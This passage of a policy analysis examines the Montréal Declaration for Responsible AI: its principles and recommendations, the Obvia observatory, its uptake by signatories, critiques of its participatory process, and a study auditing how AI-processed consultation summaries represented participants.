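| Responsibility | Responsibility |
| Justice | Equity |
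| Knowledge | No direct successor |
| – | Solidarity |
| – | Diversity and inclusion |
| – | Prudence (or caution) |
| – | Sustainable development |

The draft's principle of justice largely survives in the final principle of equity, which commits developers and users of AI to a just and equitable society. The draft's principle of knowledge, which covered critical thinking and propaganda, is harder to trace. Part of it remains in the final principle on democracy, which requires AI systems to be intelligible and open to public debate and control. The rest seems to have moved into the recommendations, two of which deal with civic education and political manipulation.

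The principle of solidarity protects the bonds between people and between generations. Dilhac said in the testimony on openparliament.ca that other documents of this kind had no such principle. In Soline's case, autonomy and privacy lead to questions about her consent, and solidarity leads to the question of whether her family will visit less once the robot looks after her. The principle of prudence is that everyone who develops AI should anticipate harm and take steps to avoid it.

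The organisers write on the Montréal Declaration website that the text was "enriched" following the process, but the available sources don't trace any of the changes to particular participants. Some changes fit what participants said. For example, participants at the health table wondered whether Soline wanted her family to know everything about her, and the final privacy principle adds intimacy. Either participants or experts could have prompted the new sustainability principle. Participants in Paris discussed the environment in October 2018, and the experts whom the team consulted included Nicolas Merveille, who co-held a research chair on life-cycle analysis, and Frank Scherrer, who directed an institute for sustainable development.

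The ten principles contain 60 sub-principles, by Dilhac's count, and Raso quotes several. If an AI system's decision affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation, the people responsible must be able to justify it in accessible language, as they would a human decision. The code of algorithms that public authorities use must be open to all, unless misuse would be seriously dangerous. These rules are fairly demanding, but others leave a lot to whoever applies them. For example, AI may cause "ill-being" if this makes a superior well-being possible, and Raso asks who decides when that is so. Dilhac told parliamentarians that the principles have no order of priority and that their weight depends on the circumstances.

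### The eight recommendations

The launch release lists eight recommendations, while Dilhac counts 35. The eight may be headings or a selection, but this could not be checked.

One recommendation calls for an organisation for independent citizen scrutiny and consultation. The title suggests that citizens would have some say in what the organisation investigates, and that it would be independent of the people it examines. The description mentions only examining and researching the uses and social effects of AI and digital technology, which a university research centre could do by publishing studies. The difference would matter to a parent whose child's school uses AlterEgo. A research centre could survey schools about the software, but a body with legal powers could make the school board disclose how long it keeps each child's profile. The release does not mention such powers.

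The report also recommends a coherent policy for auditing and certifying AI systems. An auditor could run AlterEgo on the records of children whom specialists had already assessed, then compare how often it misses or wrongly flags children from different backgrounds. Schools would know that certified software had met a set standard. The release does not specify who would write the standard or whether a school could still buy an uncertified system. The policy's stated aim is to promote responsible deployment, but it will do little to achieve this unless auditors can refuse a certificate. An audit also covers only what is in the standard. AlterEgo might be equally accurate for every group of children and still leave each child with a profile that stays with them throughout school.

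A third recommendation is to give citizens access to education that helps them understand digital technology, think critically about it and take an active part in a digital society. This is the closest match with a published workshop proposal, the AlterEgo table's request for digital literacy training, though experts would probably have recommended it anyway.

Saba and Langlois (2025) wrote in *Government Consultation on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* that most citizens and professionals still lack the knowledge to assess or oversee the use of AI. They added that people need basic digital skills before they can acquire AI literacy.

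The remaining five recommendations are broader:

- **Training in ethics:** rethink the education of people who design, develop and use AI, and invest in ethics and work across disciplines.
- **Inclusion:** use existing institutions to prevent bias and discrimination in AI.
- **Democracy:** contain political deception on malicious platforms and websites, and combat political profiling.
- **International development:** include all regions of the world without exploiting low- and middle-income countries.
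- **Environment:** have the public and private sectors plan together to keep the footprint of AI and other digital technologies sustainable.

Later work touches on several of the report's recommendations. Mila and the Université de Montréal started a summer school on responsible AI and human rights, and about 40 participants from 20 countries attended the first session in June 2023. In 2025, Saba and Langlois were still urging the federal government to adopt a national strategy for measuring and reducing AI's environmental impact.

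Political deception has received the most recent attention. In August 2026, before Quebec's general election, IVADO (2026) announced that four parties in the National Assembly had endorsed a code of conduct on AI in politics. They promised not to use AI to produce or spread content likely to mislead voters, and the Coalition avenir Québec promised not to use AI in its campaign at all. Two of the code's three directors, Dilhac and Catherine Régis, were from the Declaration's scientific team. The code's goal is close to that of the 2018 recommendation, but IVADO does not present the code as a result of it. The code relies on the parties' promises, while the recommendation was also aimed at malicious platforms and websites.

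### The observatory

The International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technology (now Obvia), in Quebec, resembles the scrutiny body the report recommended. Officials announced it on 3 December 2018, the day before the Declaration's launch, but planning had begun much earlier. The Fonds de recherche du Québec and the Université de Montréal held a workshop to discuss the project on 27 March 2018, while the citizen cafés were still going on. Nearly a hundred people from universities, ministries, civil society and the AI field took part, according to the Fonds' *Le Québec jette les bases d'un observatoire mondial sur les impacts sociétaux* (2018). ULaval Nouvelles' *Phare de réflexion sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2018) reports that the Fonds called for proposals in May.

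So the 2018 report can't have led to the observatory's creation, though the two projects may well have influenced each other. They shared a funder and some people, including Lyse Langlois, a member of the Declaration's scientific team who became the observatory's director. At the launch, Quirion said the observatory would "most certainly" base its work on the Declaration's principles.

The observatory clearly does the research part of the job the report recommended. Obvia's *Our mission* describes a network of 23 post-secondary institutions led by Université Laval, and Saba and Langlois put its membership at more than 290 researchers. They study misinformation, work, health and other subjects, write monthly briefing notes for officials, and develop ethical tools for organisations. The network also runs public webinars and, in *The International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and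 Digital Technologies*, promises an open space for "democratic deliberation".

These descriptions do not give the observatory the power to demand documents, audit a system or stop its use. It also has no settled role as the province's organiser of consultations. The government assigned its consultation on governing AI to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (Gouvernement du Québec, *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle*). The observatory was one of the main contributors (Obvia, 2024), but the Conseil published the resulting report.

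The observatory calls itself independent, and public money protects it from companies to some extent. The Fonds de recherche du Québec granted it $15 million for 2023–2028, according to ULaval Nouvelles' *Une deuxième phase pour l'Obvia* (2024). But its mission includes supporting the development of AI in Quebec, and its members sometimes help design what a watchdog would later examine. Saba and Langlois describe how researchers submitted a brief on Quebec's digital identity bill while Langlois sat on the responsible ministry's advisory committee. The legislature adopted the bill in October 2025. Such advice may improve a law more than later criticism would, but it is not independent scrutiny.

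The observatory leads a study of how ready Quebec is to apply UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is the closest it comes to examining the government. A steering committee, whose members include people from the Conseil de l'innovation and the provincial statistics institute, sets priorities and validates each stage (Obvia, 2026). The committee works with both the observatory and the government. The study could reveal gaps in public policy, but institutions rather than citizens are making the assessment.

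### How organisations have used the Declaration

By November 2021, 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations had signed the Declaration, according to a presentation by Inven-T (2021), a technology and society programme at the university. Signing is free and does not commit signatories to an inspection, so the total mainly measures goodwill.

Bretel (2023), in *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, tried to find out what organisations did after signing the Declaration, contacting nearly 150 of them and interviewing about ten. One software company had an ethicist supervise each project from design to launch. Another organisation wanted third parties to be able to inspect its models. Others talked about teaching young people to be responsible or giving each member of an organisation one vote.

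Bretel concluded that organisations were still working out the ethical and legal problems they faced. Many had little to do with computing and had signed the Declaration as a general charter of ethics. Some respondents had wanted such a charter after experiencing harassment, plagiarism or identity theft. The Declaration evidently mattered to them, but this does not show that it changed how anyone builds AI. The sample is also small and probably favourable, since organisations that had ignored the Declaration had little reason to give an interview. Dilhac was one of Bretel's supervisors, and the Université de Montréal helped fund the work.

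The clearest practical use of the Declaration is a set of questions that observatory researchers wrote for people who design, manage or deploy AI. The questions follow the ten principles, according to the Montréal Declaration's *Initiatives linked to the Declaration*. In October 2025, Saba and Langlois were still presenting the tool to the federal government as a way to identify ethical problems at each stage of a system's life. They do not report how many teams use it or what those teams changed.

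There is little evidence of other uses in 2025 and 2026. In June 2026, the newest item on the project's English home page was still the Montréal Declaration's *Improving access to AI for persons with disabilities* (2023), which announces a grant of $13,276 to put the Declaration into practice. The principles may be influencing people who no longer mention the Declaration, but that is hard to distinguish from no influence.

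### Did the process absorb its critics?

Some scholars doubt that the Declaration was ever likely to change much. Roberge, Senneville and Morin (2020), in *How to translate artificial intelligence*, treat the Declaration as a prime example of stakeholders setting the terms of debate "while avoiding substantive commitment". They borrow the idea of translation from the sociologist Michel Callon. In their account, whoever puts people's vague hopes and fears about a technology into specific language gains authority to speak about the subject.

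In Raso's account of how they apply this to Montréal, the Declaration defines in advance the problems it is supposed to solve, and so gives each participant a limited role in solving them. It mentions dangers, which signals awareness, but does not deal with them in depth. By the time critics object, the organisers have already included a mild version of the objection, and this becomes one more reason to trust the project. For example, someone who opposes any automated profiling in schools may be told that the Declaration has a principle on privacy, which shifts the conversation to how to do the profiling properly.

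The consultation's design supports part of this argument. Experts chose the first seven values, the scenarios began with AI already in use, and the brief was to recommend a responsible rollout. None of the eight main recommendations would ban a type of AI system, although the one on combating political profiling comes fairly close.

On the other hand, the list of values did change, and the final principle on democracy calls for democratic control of AI, which could include a decision not to use it. An audit policy would also be a substantive commitment for any government that adopted one. The theory also leaves organisers no good way to respond to criticism, since those who ignore it are considered closed-minded and those who accept it are considered to be neutralising it. A fairer test is whether the principles ever led a signatory to give up something, such as a contract or a product. The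 accounts of responsibility that Bretel collected include no such case.

Dilhac's testimony offers an answer to this kind of criticism, although it does not mention Roberge and colleagues. Dilhac accepted that the Declaration was non-binding and compared it to the Helsinki Declaration, the statement of ethical principles for medical research on people. In his view, principles come first, and others then turn them into industrial standards and laws that suit each sector, so privacy rules for hospitals would differ from those for banks. He said the team was already working on standards, including for AI in public administration, and hoped to consult people across Canada on human rights in a digital society.

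Montréal lacked the institutional backing that gave the Helsinki principles practical force. Ethics committees and medical journals expect researchers to follow the Helsinki principles, and a researcher who refuses may be unable to run a trial or publish the results. Certification could have played a similar part for AI, but a university can only recommend it. One of Bretel's respondents observed that ethics works faster than law but has less power to compel. The respondent also thought that organisations were leaving new technologies to ethicists for longer and longer because this was cheaper and more flexible. If so, ethical principles can delay legislation as well as help prepare for it.

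### How to measure the participants' influence

A recent study shows how researchers could check what happens to participants' views. In October 2025, the Canadian government held an online consultation on its AI strategy. More than 11,300 people took part, according to the Government of Canada's *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d'IA* (2026). Officials used language models, with human review, to process the replies. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compares the replies on two topics with the government's six-sentence summary of each. Mahajan counts 5,253 respondents, but that total includes 2,392 people twice because they answered on both topics, so the replies came from 2,861 people.

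Mahajan first used a language model to turn each reply and each summary sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The coverage score for participant *i* is

c(i) = max_j cos(e_i, s_j)

where e_i represents the participant's reply and s_j represents sentence *j* of the summary. The cosine is higher when two texts are closer in meaning, so the score shows how near a reply comes to its best match in the summary. Mahajan then replaced the six sentences with six randomly chosen replies, and repeated this 2,000 times for comparison.

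| | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 2,496 | 2,757 |
| Average score, official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average score, random replies | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Participants classed as excluded | 16.9% | 15.3% |

On average, random replies matched the participants' views better than the official summaries did. The exclusion rates are less striking than they look because Mahajan classed people as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people fall below that line.

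The summaries excluded 88.1% of people who expressed distrust of technology and its oversight and 78.6% of those who criticised the way schools adopt technology, but none of those who wrote about workforce skills. Mahajan concludes that the summaries mainly left out dissent. This is broadly convincing, but there are exceptions. Only 0.7% of a group sceptical about AI in education were excluded, compared with half of a group that wanted to build trust through transparency and regulation.

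Similarity between a summary and what participants said also doesn't show that they had influence, because a government can summarise an objection accurately and then ignore it. A summary can also mention a subject but reverse the participants' point, as one sentence Mahajan found seemed to do.

For Montréal, researchers would need the notes from each table and the successive drafts of the Declaration, which would also fill some of the gaps in the public record that Raso criticised. If 500 people each sat at one table of five to eight, there were roughly 60 to 100 tables, few enough for people to read all the notes. They could also include what was said in French, whereas Mahajan left out French replies. Readers could list every proposal and objection, then mark whether the drafters accepted it, changed it or dropped it. They could also check whether a table raised the environment before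 it appeared in a draft. Even if one did, the experts might have added it anyway, so researchers would also need the drafters' own notes and reasons.

The organisers put Lise Gauvin in charge of evaluating the process and its impact, but no published results of that evaluation have been found. The Montréal Declaration (2022) announced an activity report on the first four years, which lists initiatives that the principles inspired and sets priorities. Its writers consulted the Declaration's authors, partner organisations and signatory organisations. The notice does not mention consulting the citizens who had attended the workshops.
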